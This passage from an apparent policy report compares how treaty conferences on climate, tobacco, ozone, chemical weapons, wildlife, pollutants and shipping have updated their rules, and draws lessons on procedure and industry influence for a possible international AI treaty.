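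Drafting could have done much less to speed up the Article 6 rules, the loss and damage fund or the Antalya pact. None of them needed ratification, and each stalled because governments with something to lose would not accept the text. Their objections caused delay because decisions required consensus. A majority vote could have adopted some of the texts sooner, but it could not have made the outvoted governments pay into the fund or cut fossil fuel production.

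The climate record therefore supports the sceptics where states dispute who bears the cost, and the defenders where states have already accepted the change. A narrow update may take less time than these cases suggest, since most of them involved new treaties, new targets or new money. An AI conference that only had to adjust a compute threshold would face a smaller task, unless the new threshold determined which countries could keep building frontier models. In that case, governments would have as much reason to block it as oil exporters had to block the wording on fossil fuels.

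Procedure and disagreement are also hard to separate as causes of delay because states choose their own procedures. The consensus rule suited oil exporters, and they helped keep a voting rule from being adopted at the first conference, which itself had to decide by consensus. States that want an AI conference to vote would need to put the voting rule in the treaty itself, before governments know which decisions they are likely to lose.

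## Tobacco: how a conference met products that arrived after the treaty

The climate conferences have argued about the same fuels for three decades, so the tobacco treaty is a better test of whether a conference of the parties (COP) can govern a technology that the treaty's drafters did not plan for. States adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC) in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. Its 183 parties promised to control the advertising, packaging and contents of "tobacco products". The treaty defines these as products made at least partly from tobacco leaf for smoking, sucking, chewing or snuffing, as quoted in the WHO FCTC secretariat's *Information note on classification of novel and emerging tobacco products* (2023).

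Two newer kinds of product tested that definition. E-cigarettes contain no tobacco leaf and heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales. Heated tobacco products warm tobacco to produce an aerosol. The same conference dealt with both under the same rules. It asked for a report on heated tobacco products and recognised 23 months later that the treaty covers them. E-cigarettes came before the conference in 2010, and the parties are due to discuss them again in 2027.

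### Guidelines instead of amendments

The COP normally meets every two years. It can adopt decisions, guidelines, protocols, annexes and amendments, according to the Council of the European Union's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC)* (2017). To put e-cigarettes fully under the treaty, the parties could have amended the definition or negotiated a protocol on nicotine products, but either would have needed ratification.

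Most of the COP's work goes into guidelines instead. These non-binding texts explain how governments should carry out articles of the treaty. By the end of 2016 the COP had adopted eight sets covering nine articles, on subjects including taxes, smoke-free places, packaging and help with quitting. Governments accept such texts partly because they don't have to follow them. When the EU had reservations in 2016 about a reference to higher taxes in a decision on water pipes, the secretariat assured it that the decision was not binding.

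### The e-cigarette and heated-tobacco decisions

At the 2010 session in Punta del Este, the secretariat presented a report on smokeless tobacco and e-cigarettes. The parties asked it to prepare a fuller report with the WHO, based on governments' experience, for the next session. Their one-sentence decision, published in WHO FCTC's *Decisions and ancillary documents* (2011), gave governments no advice about the products.

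**In Seoul in 2012**, the parties had the fuller report and asked the WHO for another, which would identify options for controlling e-cigarettes and examine the emerging evidence on health, according to the session's records, published by WHO FCTC. Asking for evidence was reasonable, but each request delayed action by two years because the parties could not act on the answer until the next session.

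**2014, Moscow.** The COP gave its first advice on e-cigarettes, 47 months after its first request for a report. By then some governments had banned their sale, while others regulated them as medicines or tobacco, or not at all. The adopted text, in WHO FCTC's *Electronic nicotine delivery systems and electronic non-nicotine delivery systems*, invited parties to consider measures with four aims:

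- to keep young people and non-smokers from starting;
- to limit the health risks to users and bystanders;
- to stop unproven health claims;
- to protect tobacco policy from commercial interests.

The COP also invited parties to consider "prohibiting or regulating" e-cigarettes under any legal category they thought appropriate. A country that banned e-cigarettes and one that allowed their sale as ordinary consumer goods could both say they were following this advice. Only on advertising did the COP use a stronger verb, urging governments to consider banning or restricting it. The COP had not decided what kind of product an e-cigarette was, and it asked the WHO for a further report.

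**2016, New Delhi.** That report offered more specific options, such as banning or restricting flavours that appeal to minors. The COP invited parties to apply such measures to prohibit or restrict the manufacture, import, sale and use of e-cigarettes, "as appropriate". It again recommended no single approach and appointed nobody to write guidelines. Japan Tobacco International objected even to this, arguing in Tobacco Reporter's *‘WHO pursuing stealth prohibition’* (2016) that the COP had no power to give itself a mandate over products that contain no tobacco. At the same session, the parties asked the WHO to keep examining the market for newer tobacco products, including heated tobacco.

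In Geneva in 2018, the EU proposed a decision on heated tobacco, co-sponsored by Turkey, South Korea and Brazil. The proposal had overwhelming support, according to the Council of the European Union's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco control (FCTC)* (2018). The parties recognised that heated tobacco products are tobacco products and therefore come under the convention. Manufacturers had argued that a softer approach could save lives, as BSS/AFP's *UN treaty cracks down on heated tobacco products* (2018) reported, but the parties rejected the argument. They did not need to amend the convention, because the products contain tobacco leaf and so already met its definition of tobacco products. The parties also discussed e-cigarettes, but nobody proposed a decision on them.

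The 2018 decision left practical questions open, including whether the aerosol from heated tobacco counts as smoke. The World Customs Organization, which maintains the codes that customs officers use, was meanwhile considering a new heading for products "intended for inhalation without combustion". The treaty's secretariat opposed that phrase because it feared the wording would suggest the products made no smoke, which could help them escape smoke-free laws. Customs officials could therefore have influenced the answer before the treaty's parties had discussed the question.

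The pandemic delayed the session by a year, to November 2021, moved it online and shortened its agenda. In July, the WHO had finished the research report that the parties requested in 2018, *Comprehensive report on research and evidence on novel and emerging tobacco products* (2021). The parties still deferred discussion of these products until they could meet in person. Vital Strategies (2021), a health organisation that observed the session, reported that some delegates feared the delay would help companies sell more, while others thought the science was not yet rigorous enough for a consensus.

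The 2024 session in Panama City had been postponed from the previous November because of security problems in Panama. Stawiska (2024) reported in *WHO FCTC Conference of Parties Adopts New Decision* that Guatemala, the Philippines, China, Russia, and Antigua and Barbuda called for more debate and research on the new products. The secretariat later told TobaccoIntelligence that the COP had made no standalone decision on heated tobacco or e-cigarettes. In a more general decision, the parties urged one another to monitor new products and inform the public about nicotine addiction.

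In Geneva in 2025, several parties tried another legal basis, Article 5.2(b), which requires each party to adopt policies for preventing and reducing "nicotine addiction" as well as tobacco use and does not mention tobacco leaf. Reports to the COP in 2012 and 2014 had already mentioned this duty in connection with e-cigarettes. But the COP had never specifically considered how governments should carry it out, according to WHO FCTC's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption, nicotine addiction* (2025). The form governments use to report their progress has no question about it either.

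Brazil proposed a text encouraging governments to do more to prevent nicotine addiction. Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed one closer to the industry's position (Sassmannshausen, 2025, *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*). After many hours without consensus, the parties carried the item over to their 2027 session in Yerevan, Armenia. That week they did agree to press for a ban on using or selling e-cigarettes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches on United Nations premises.

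Canfil's experiment with national security lawyers suggested that general wording helps a treaty cover new inventions. The nicotine clause has such wording, yet for nearly 20 years the COP did not work out what the clause required.

### Contents guidelines, unfinished since 2006

The parties have spent even longer on guidelines about what goes into ordinary tobacco products. Articles 9 and 10 cover regulating the contents of these products and making manufacturers disclose them. The first COP set up a working group in 2006 to write guidelines. According to WHO FCTC's *Regulation of contents and disclosure of tobacco products* (2025), the parties adopted partial guidelines in 2010 and added to them in 2012 and 2016. In the 2016 additions, they recommended that governments ban attractive design features and ask for reports on ingredients.

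The working group submitted no report to the 2018 session. The parties suspended the group and asked experts why so few governments were implementing the two articles. The experts found that governments did not fully understand the requirements and lacked money and technical staff. The experts also cited legal and political obstacles and industry interference.

In 2024 the parties disagreed about who should finish the guidelines. Many wanted a new group of experts, who they thought could better gather the missing science, while others wanted the old working group back. Before the 2025 session the COP's bureau proposed postponing this question and helping governments use the largely complete guidelines they already had. Campaigners for stricter tobacco control backed the proposal, and Global Alliance for Tobacco Control's *Implementation of Articles 9 and 10 of the WHO FCTC* (2025) recommended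 adopting it without amendment. The parties could not agree on the proposal, so this item will also go to Yerevan.

No new technology caused this delay, and part of the argument was only about which kind of committee should draft the guidelines. The experts' findings also suggest that finishing them sooner would have had a limited effect, because many governments lacked the means to apply the parts they already had.

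### Where the conference did act

The parties adopted the early guidelines fairly quickly. Those on advertising and on protecting policy from the tobacco industry came in 2008, and those on education and help with quitting followed in 2010. They covered familiar products and measures that some governments had already tried, which probably made agreement easier.

The parties have also adopted one protocol, against the illicit trade in tobacco. Delegates of more than 140 parties approved it on 12 November 2012, according to UICC's *New international protocol adopted to combat illicit trade in tobacco products* (2012). It needed 40 ratifications to take effect and had 25 four years later. The COP had to spend the $300,000 it had set aside for the protocol's first meeting on other preparations. The protocol took effect on 25 September 2018, and 62 parties had joined by February 2024.

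Even then, the main duties came later. Once the protocol takes effect for a party, that party has five years to put tracking codes on cigarette packets and ten years to put them on other tobacco products. For the first 40 or so members, those deadlines fall in 2023 and 2028. The parties adopted the protocol at the same session where they asked the WHO for ways to control e-cigarettes, yet it repeats the convention's definition of tobacco products, which depends on tobacco leaf.

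The advertising guidelines are the best example of the COP updating its own work. The 2008 text was written when companies commonly advertised on billboards, in magazines and on television. Think Global Health describes how social media then let them reach customers across borders, often through platforms that national regulators could not control. The parties asked for an expert group in 2016, set up a working group in 2018 and adopted stronger guidelines on cross-border advertising and entertainment media in 2024.

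Article 2.1 encourages parties to adopt measures that go further than the treaty requires. In 2024 the COP asked experts to describe some, and 21 months later, in 2025, it invited governments "to note" the resulting list, which includes bans on selling cigarettes to anyone born after a certain year. WHO FCTC's *Forward-looking tobacco control measures* (2025) describes every measure as voluntary and the list as incomplete.

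| Work | Start | Outcome | Months | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of measures beyond the treaty | February 2024 | Noted, November 2025 | 21 | None |
| Heated tobacco recognised as tobacco | November 2016 | Agreed, October 2018 | 23 | Confirms that existing duties apply |
| First advice on e-cigarettes | November 2010 | Agreed, October 2014 | 47 | None |
| Illicit trade protocol, ratification only | November 2012 | In force, September 2018 | 70 | Binds states that join |
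| Update on cross-border advertising | November 2016 | Agreed, February 2024 | 87 | None |
| Complete guidelines on contents | February 2006 | Unfinished, November 2025 | 237 so far | None |

Legal force explains little of the variation in speed in this table, since the fastest and slowest items are both non-binding. The one quick result with legal weight, on heated tobacco, applied a definition the parties had already accepted.

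### Why e-cigarettes stalled

Think Global Health argues that the COP cannot keep up with the industry's products, partly because it meets every two years. That schedule did slow the start, since with yearly meetings the parties could have requested the same two reports and given their first advice in 2012 instead of 2014. It explains less of what followed, because by 2016 the parties had evidence and a list of options. The last two sessions were 21 months apart, an unusually short gap. The bureau knew of no significant change in governments' positions on the contents guidelines during that time, so more frequent meetings would probably not have brought agreement.

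Consensus gave the objectors power, but the tobacco parties, unlike the climate parties, can fall back on a three-quarters vote. If all 160 parties represented at the 2025 session had voted, defeating a text would have taken 41 votes, far more than the handful of countries that Stawiska names as wanting more debate in 2024. Nobody knows how the others would have voted, because the parties did not hold a vote and left the matter for 2027. They may have seen little point in voting on advice that the losing side could ignore. Governments might likewise not use a voting clause in an AI treaty to adopt guidelines, but they would have more reason to use it for rules that bound the minority.

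Campaigners mostly blame the industry. The treaty has an unusual safeguard, Article 5.3, which requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. The guidelines on that article are based on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. Under them, officials should meet companies only when strictly necessary, and openly. In 2010 the COP refused observer status to the International Tobacco Growers Association.

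These safeguards are weakest for government delegates. In 2018 the COP required delegates from campaign groups and other international organisations, along with journalists and members of the public, to sign conflict-of-interest forms. Governments would agree only to indicate that they had followed Article 5.3 when choosing their own representatives. This lighter rule applied to the only participants who could block a decision. In 2021 the Philippine health department publicly dissociated itself from comments by the country's delegation. In 2025 Gan Quan of Vital Strategies told Sassmannshausen that the composition of delegations was "a bit out of control".

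In an internal email on the last day of the Moscow session, Koddermann (2014) told colleagues at Philip Morris International that the e-cigarette decision met all the company's aims. The decision did not recommend banning e-cigarettes or treating them as cigarettes, avoided "extreme" measures, and created no working group to write guidelines. The company had also spent two years trying to prevent guidelines on testing and reporting the contents of tobacco products, and it succeeded at that session.

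The email is strong evidence of a campaign but weaker evidence that the campaign decided the result, since the staff who ran it had reason to claim success. In 2016 the EU also wanted no working group and no guidelines on e-cigarettes. It already had its own law on them and was pleased that the COP's decision matched it. The company's success on contents was partly temporary, because two years later the parties recommended reporting on ingredients.

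Companies also opposed the heated tobacco decision, but governments adopted it under the same meeting schedule, decision rules and safeguards as for e-cigarettes. Unlike e-cigarettes, heated tobacco already fit the treaty's definition, and most governments agreed on what to do about it. Industry pressure probably matters most when governments are already divided, as they are over e-cigarettes.

### Whether the delay prevented a bad rule

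That division is partly a real dispute about health. Supporters of harm reduction think governments should encourage smokers who will not quit nicotine to switch to less dangerous products. *COP Out*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that such products carry up to 95 per cent less risk than smoking. It points to Sweden, where smoking fell from more than 20 per cent in 2000 to less than 6 per cent in 2021 while many people used snus, a form of oral tobacco. It also cites Britain's plan to offer vaping kits to a million smokers. The Swedish example is suggestive, but Sweden also used other tobacco controls, and evidence about snus may not apply to e-cigarettes.

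For people who accept this argument, a strict rule would have been worse than none. When rumours of a proposed ban spread in 2016, harm-reduction advisers quoted by Vaping Post warned that a ban would do "untold harm to millions of smokers". If e-cigarettes are much safer and help people stop smoking, advice to regulate them exactly like cigarettes could have kept some people smoking. Without a common rule, countries could also try different policies and compare the results.

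The opposing case is mainly about young people. WHO's *Progress report on technical matters related to Articles 9 and 10* (2023) describes a review that put current e-cigarette use among children and adolescents at about 8 per cent overall, with national figures from 1 to 33 per cent. A second review found that non-smokers under 20 who used e-cigarettes were more than twice as likely to take up tobacco within 6 to 24 months. Teenagers who try e-cigarettes may be more willing to try tobacco anyway, so this does not prove that e-cigarettes led them to smoke. It is still a good reason to treat sales to adults who smoke differently from sales to teenagers.

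Without an agreement, any government could still ban e-cigarettes, so the deadlock did not protect harm reduction everywhere. It has also blocked proposals from both sides. In 2024 a group of countries led by Saint Kitts and Nevis failed to get the COP to define harm reduction and study how to include it in the treaty. Meanwhile the market has kept changing, and by 2023 the COP's papers also covered disposable e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches, although the parties had still not agreed how to treat the original devices. If they adopt a rule in Yerevan, there will be more products on the market and more people already using them than there were in 2014.

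The uncertainty may still have justified waiting to choose between a ban and lighter regulation. It is a weaker reason for having no common minimum rules on matters where the two sides are closer, such as sales to children.

### What an AI conference could take from this

The tobacco treaty missed e-cigarettes because its drafters had defined the product by an ingredient. An AI treaty that capped training computation would similarly miss a system whose abilities came from computation used after training. A broader duty to prevent dangerous capabilities, however developers produced them, would cover that system. The history of the nicotine clause suggests such a duty also needs a procedure for new systems. For example, the treaty could require the secretariat to list new types of system each year and the COP to decide within a fixed time whether the duty applied to them.

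A provision like Article 2.1 would be useful in an AI treaty, but less so than in the tobacco treaty. Article 2.1 lets governments adopt stricter rules without waiting for the COP, so a slow conference does not hold back countries that want to do more. A country that bans flavoured e-cigarettes can expect fewer of its own teenagers to use them, even if its neighbour does nothing and some smuggling continues. Restricting dangerous AI models protects a country less, because people can still attack that country's computers with a model built elsewhere.

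Governments would also disagree about whether some AI systems reduce harm. A model that finds software flaws could help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them, and countries with different industries and enemies would weigh those uses differently. Tobacco regulators could compare several years of national experience before deciding, but if an AI conference waited that long, its evidence would be about models that few people still used.

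Article 5.3 would be the hardest feature to copy. Tobacco regulators can limit contact with companies because the treaty aims to reduce tobacco use. Most governments want their AI companies to grow, and regulators need the companies' technical knowledge and access to their models. A rule that assumed an irreconcilable conflict would therefore be hard to agree on and might leave the conference poorly informed. Narrower rules could still work. The illicit trade protocol forbids governments to delegate their tracking duties to the tobacco industry, and an AI treaty could similarly require that someone other than the developer carry out the decisive safety tests. It could also make government delegates declare their financial interests, which the tobacco parties have required of observers but not of their own delegates.

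## Ozone, chemical weapons and other treaties with faster procedures

The parties to the tobacco treaty spent most of their time on advice that no government had to follow. Parties to a few other treaties can change binding duties without new ratification, so those treaties are a more direct test of whether better drafting can speed up a conference. Parties to the ozone treaty have been making such changes since 1990.

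### How the ozone treaty tightens a limit

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits production and consumption of chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under Article 2(9), the parties can change those limits through an adjustment. The secretariat must send every party the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote. The UN then notifies all governments, and the new limit takes effect six months after that notice. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the clause that makes these decisions "binding on all Parties", including any that voted against.

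An adjustment needs more than a two-thirds vote. At first, the majority also had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the biggest users great weight. In 1990 the parties agreed to an amendment, published by UNEP, that replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties. If 150 parties vote and 110 are developing countries, a text with 100 votes passes the two-thirds test. But if all 100 votes come from developing countries, the text still fails, because it also needs 21 votes from the other 40 parties. The parties have never had to count votes, because they have adopted every adjustment by consensus.

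Adjustments cover only substances already in the treaty's annexes, and adding a new one requires an amendment. This restriction makes the power acceptable because a parliament that ratified the protocol in 1988 knew which chemicals a later vote could affect and that the worst case was a complete ban on them.

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* records that the parties have used the power seven times, beginning at their second meeting. At four of those meetings they also adopted an amendment. The figures below are the number of months from a change's adoption to the date it took effect.

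| Meeting | Main adjustment | Months | Amendment at the same meeting | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | CFCs to end by 2000 | 8 | Added more ozone-depleting chemicals | 25 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | CFCs to end by 1996 | 10 | Added HCFCs and methyl bromide | 19 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | Methyl bromide to end by 2010 | 8 | None | – |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Methyl bromide to end by 2005 | 9 | Required trade licences | 26 |
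| Beijing, December 1999 | Tighter limits on production for developing countries' needs | 8 | Added one chemical and limits on making HCFCs | 27 |
| Montreal, September 2007 | HCFCs to end ten years earlier | 8 | None | – |
| Quito, November 2018 | A few small uses of HCFCs may continue | 7 | None | – |

The end dates are those for developed countries. HCFCs are hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which do less damage than CFCs and served as temporary replacements.

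The four meetings that adopted both adjustments and amendments come close to an experiment, because the same governments agreed on both in the same week. On average, the adjustments took effect after about nine months and the amendments after about 24. When an amendment took effect, it bound only the 20 or so states that had ratified it by then. The United States did not join the 1997 amendment until 2003.

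In 1987 the parties agreed to halve CFC use by mid-1998. A little over five years later, they adopted a rule ending it by 1996, and no parliament had to ratify the new date.

### Where the fast procedure stopped

In October 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, though they do not destroy ozone. They were not in the annexes, so the parties needed an amendment to limit them.

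Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls in 2009. India, China and the Gulf states resisted for years. Some argued that a greenhouse gas should be handled in the climate talks, and hot countries feared that the replacements would cost more or work badly in their air conditioners. The parties eventually agreed on different timetables. Most developed countries began their cuts in 2019, most developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2024, and a group that includes India and Saudi Arabia has until 2028 to do so.

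The Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019, 27 months after adoption. That was the earliest date its text allowed, and the twenty ratifications it needed had come within 13 months. The seven years of argument before adoption delayed it far more. Ratification affected coverage more than timing, since China did not join until 2021 and the United States until 2022. HFCs are now in the annexes, so the parties to the amendment can tighten the limits on them by adjustment, without another amendment.

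### Whether the subject was simply easy

Many people attribute the ozone treaty's speed to its subject. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could also sell the replacements. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the total, told US senators in early March 1988 that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Honeywell and Chemours later supported limits on HFCs after developing newer gases to sell in their place.

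The explanation is partly right, but the replacements were less ready than it suggests. In 1987 the main substitute for CFCs in refrigerators was not yet in commercial production, and electronics firms still relied on a CFC to clean circuit boards. Companies invested in alternatives partly because the protocol guaranteed a market for them and put competitors under the same limits. The protocol therefore helped create the substitutes that later made stricter rules easy to accept.

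Methyl bromide came under the same procedure as CFCs, and its legal rules changed just as quickly, but farming practice took much longer to change. Farmers used it to fumigate soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and no single alternative suited every soil and pest. The parties set an end date in 1995 and brought it forward in 1997, and each adjustment took effect in less than ten months. But the treaty let governments request exemptions for "critical uses". For 2005, the first year of the ban in developed countries, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and it kept requesting smaller ones for another decade.

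Governments also gave countries reasons to accept the limits. A fund set up in 1990 pays developing countries' extra costs, and those countries usually had about ten more years to comply. The protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it, so a country that left over a strict adjustment could have lost its suppliers or its export markets. Expert panels, which the next section describes, told the parties which uses they could end. It is hard to say how much each of these sped up the process. Article 2(9) would be easier for an AI treaty to copy than these other measures, but it might not produce the same speed without them.

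### Adding a nerve agent to the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar procedure to a more politically difficult subject. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses and has the strictest rules.

Article XV of the convention makes its main text very hard to amend. At least a third of the parties must first support holding a special conference to consider an amendment. A majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it.

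The schedules are much easier to change. Any party can send a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the council recommends the change and no party objects in the following 90 days, the change is approved. It binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. The whole process can take less than a year, and no government can opt out.

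A single objection sends a proposed change to the next yearly conference, which can still approve it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. MIRI's treaty drafts borrow from this model.

The parties first changed the schedules after an attack with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The dates come mainly from the decisions in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

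| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attackers poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter in Salisbury, England |
| 12 April 2018 | The OPCW confirms the identity of the chemical |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose listing two families of Novichoks |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes its own list of five groups of chemicals |
| 14 January 2019 | The council recommends the joint proposal |
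| 25 February 2019 | The council turns down the Russian proposal |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first result and Burundi to the second |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts both proposals, with one group removed from Russia's |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect for all parties |

A binding rule came 27 months after the attack, and more than seven of those months passed before anyone made a formal proposal. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that governments, including Russia's, were already calling for changes to the list in April 2018. They asked the OPCW's staff to prepare the changes, apparently without realising that a party had to make the request.

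Under the treaty's deadlines, an objector could delay the change but not stop it. Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months. Without the objection, the 90-day objection period would have ended in mid-April 2019, and the change could have taken effect in October of that year.

The procedure worked even though Britain had accused Russia of carrying out the attack, which Russia denied. Each side also got something. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that the Russian list included carbamates, a different class of poison that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War. The council had objected mainly to the fifth group on the Russian list, which the OPCW's staff thought did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Once Russia dropped it, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The OPCW's scientific advisers had reportedly found no peaceful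 use for Novichoks, so listing them threatened no country's industry. On the day of the decision, the same governments could not agree on the organisation's budget, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

The case looks much less impressive when measured from the time governments first knew about the weapon. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new class of nerve agent. A former Soviet chemist later published the structures in a book. Nobody proposed listing them until about a decade after that, when someone used one in an English city. The quick procedure was available from 1997, when the convention took effect, but governments did not use it for over 20 years. Governments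 that learn of a dangerous AI capability through spying or secret tests could have the same reasons to keep quiet.

Novichoks were already banned as weapons during the delay, because the treaty's general ban covered them. Listing them added duties to declare and inspect, which extended what inspectors could check. Canfil's example of a precise treaty that needed amending to cover Novichoks therefore needs qualifying.

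The lists also leave gaps. In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Kelle reports that the chemical was on none of the schedules, although its structure combined features of several chemicals the parties had just added. Three of the four new entries covered families of chemicals, but the third Russian group covered a single compound, and Costanzi and Koblentz urged the parties to extend it to closely related compounds. An AI rule that named particular models or training methods would have the same weakness, because developers could avoid the rule by changing a detail.

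A known starting date helps governments prepare, but it also gives them time to avoid a new duty. States did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before June 2020. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia had announced that it would demolish the site where former Soviet scientists say the Novichok work began. For laboratories still in use, OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set 2 October 2020 as the first deadline for declarations and told governments to review their own laws. The changes took effect for Canada, one of the countries that proposed them, on 5 February 2021, according to the Canadian treaty series.

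### Fast rules that let a state opt out

Treaties on wildlife, pollution and shipping also avoid ratification, but they let a government that dislikes a change stay outside it.

Under CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, a two-thirds vote can put a species under trade controls. The new listing takes effect 90 days after the conference ends, except for parties that enter a reservation in that time. In October 2016 the parties listed all rosewoods to reduce illegal logging, and the controls began on 2 January 2017. Musicians and instrument makers then found that many guitars and clarinets needed permits to cross a border. At their next conference, the parties agreed to exempt finished instruments, and the exemption took effect in November 2019, nearly three years after the controls began. The legal procedure accounted for only 90 days of that time, and most of the rest was spent waiting for the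 conference.

CITES parties can also decide quickly not to act. In 2010 Monaco proposed banning international trade in Atlantic bluefin tuna, most of which went to Japan. The parties rejected the proposal by 68 votes to 20.

The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that last for years and build up in animals. A committee of experts reviews each proposed chemical in stages. The conference then decides whether to list it, by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. A listing takes effect one year after the UN notifies the parties, and governments can object during that year. Some governments declared when they joined that they would be bound only by listings they ratified. Sweden proposed PFOS, a chemical used in stain repellents and firefighting foam, in 2005. The parties listed it in May 2009, and the rule took effect in August 2010, five years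 after the proposal. The review and the wait for a conference took up most of that time.

Shipping has the clearest record of the effects of a change in procedure. Amendments to International Maritime Organization (IMO) treaties used to take effect only after two-thirds of a treaty's members had accepted them. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea reached that threshold. Newer treaties use tacit acceptance, and their amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

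*Article 16* (1973) of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires the IMO to circulate a proposed amendment at least six months before a committee considers it. Two-thirds of the parties voting must adopt it. The amendment then counts as accepted after at least ten months, unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. It takes effect six months later for all parties except those that have refused it. A rule on reporting fuel use followed the minimum timetable. The IMO approved it in April 2016 and adopted it that October. Its resolution set 1 September 2017 as the date of acceptance, and the rule took effect on 1 March 2018.

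### Asbestos and the cost of a veto

The Rotterdam Convention governs trade in hazardous chemicals. When the conference lists a chemical, exporters must respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it, but the listing does not ban the chemical. The conference sets the date on which a listing becomes binding, and no party can opt out. In principle, this could be faster than any of the procedures above, but a listing needs consensus, and the conference cannot vote if consensus fails.

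In 2004 the parties listed four forms of asbestos that hardly anyone still traded. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, also causes cancer but still had large producers and buyers. The conference first considered listing it in 2006, and a few governments have blocked the listing ever since, most recently in 2025. They have included Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe and, until 2012, Canada. In 2017 a group of African states proposed allowing a three-quarters vote as a last resort, without success.

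All five kinds of asbestos posed the same type of hazard and fell under the same rule. But only chrysotile was still profitable, and the consensus rule let the countries that profited from it block even a duty to inform and ask.

### Shipping's carbon price

Majority voting and tacit acceptance would not necessarily solve the problem seen in the asbestos case. The IMO has both, and it still failed to adopt its most important climate measure.

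The Net-Zero Framework would require ships to move gradually to cleaner fuels and charge owners who missed the targets. The IMO wrote it as an addition to MARPOL so that tacit acceptance would apply. A committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, and planned to adopt it in October. It would then have taken effect in 2027.

The United States campaigned against the Net-Zero Framework over the summer and threatened governments that supported it with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. At the October session, American delegates also asked for a rule that two-thirds of the parties must expressly accept the amendment, which MARPOL allows the committee to require when it adopts one. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that most speakers wanted to keep tacit acceptance, and that Brazil's delegate said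 express acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". China supported the framework but appeared to favour express acceptance.

The committee never voted on adopting the framework. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to Bureau Veritas' *Marine environment protection committee*. Adjourning needed only a simple majority, whereas adopting the framework needed two-thirds. If the same 106 governments had voted on adoption, it would have needed 71 votes, 22 more than the 49 cast against adjourning.

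The draft also set fixed calendar dates based on the timing of the tacit procedure. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from an association of shipowners, explains that the rules could enter into force no sooner than 16 months after adoption, so a year's delay made the dates unusable. Three routine amendments in the same package also stalled. The committee adopted one of them, a plan to limit air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic, the following spring, as DNV's *IMO MEPC 84* notes. Drafters could avoid some of these problems by setting deadlines as a number of months after adoption and by keeping routine updates out of disputed packages.

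The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December 2026, but the IMO extended its regular committee meeting into that day instead. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations now argued that no compulsory payment could come under that part of MARPOL. This resembles the early objection to HFCs, because in both cases opponents said that governments had joined the treaty for another purpose and had not agreed to this use of its procedure.

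Delegates agreed on the outline of a new text, to be negotiated in April 2027. It would replace two sets of emission targets with a single set that would split later, on a date still to be decided. Companies could meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping projects and might earn a return on them, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Carbon Brief found that most parties, including China, the EU, Brazil and small island states, still supported the original framework.

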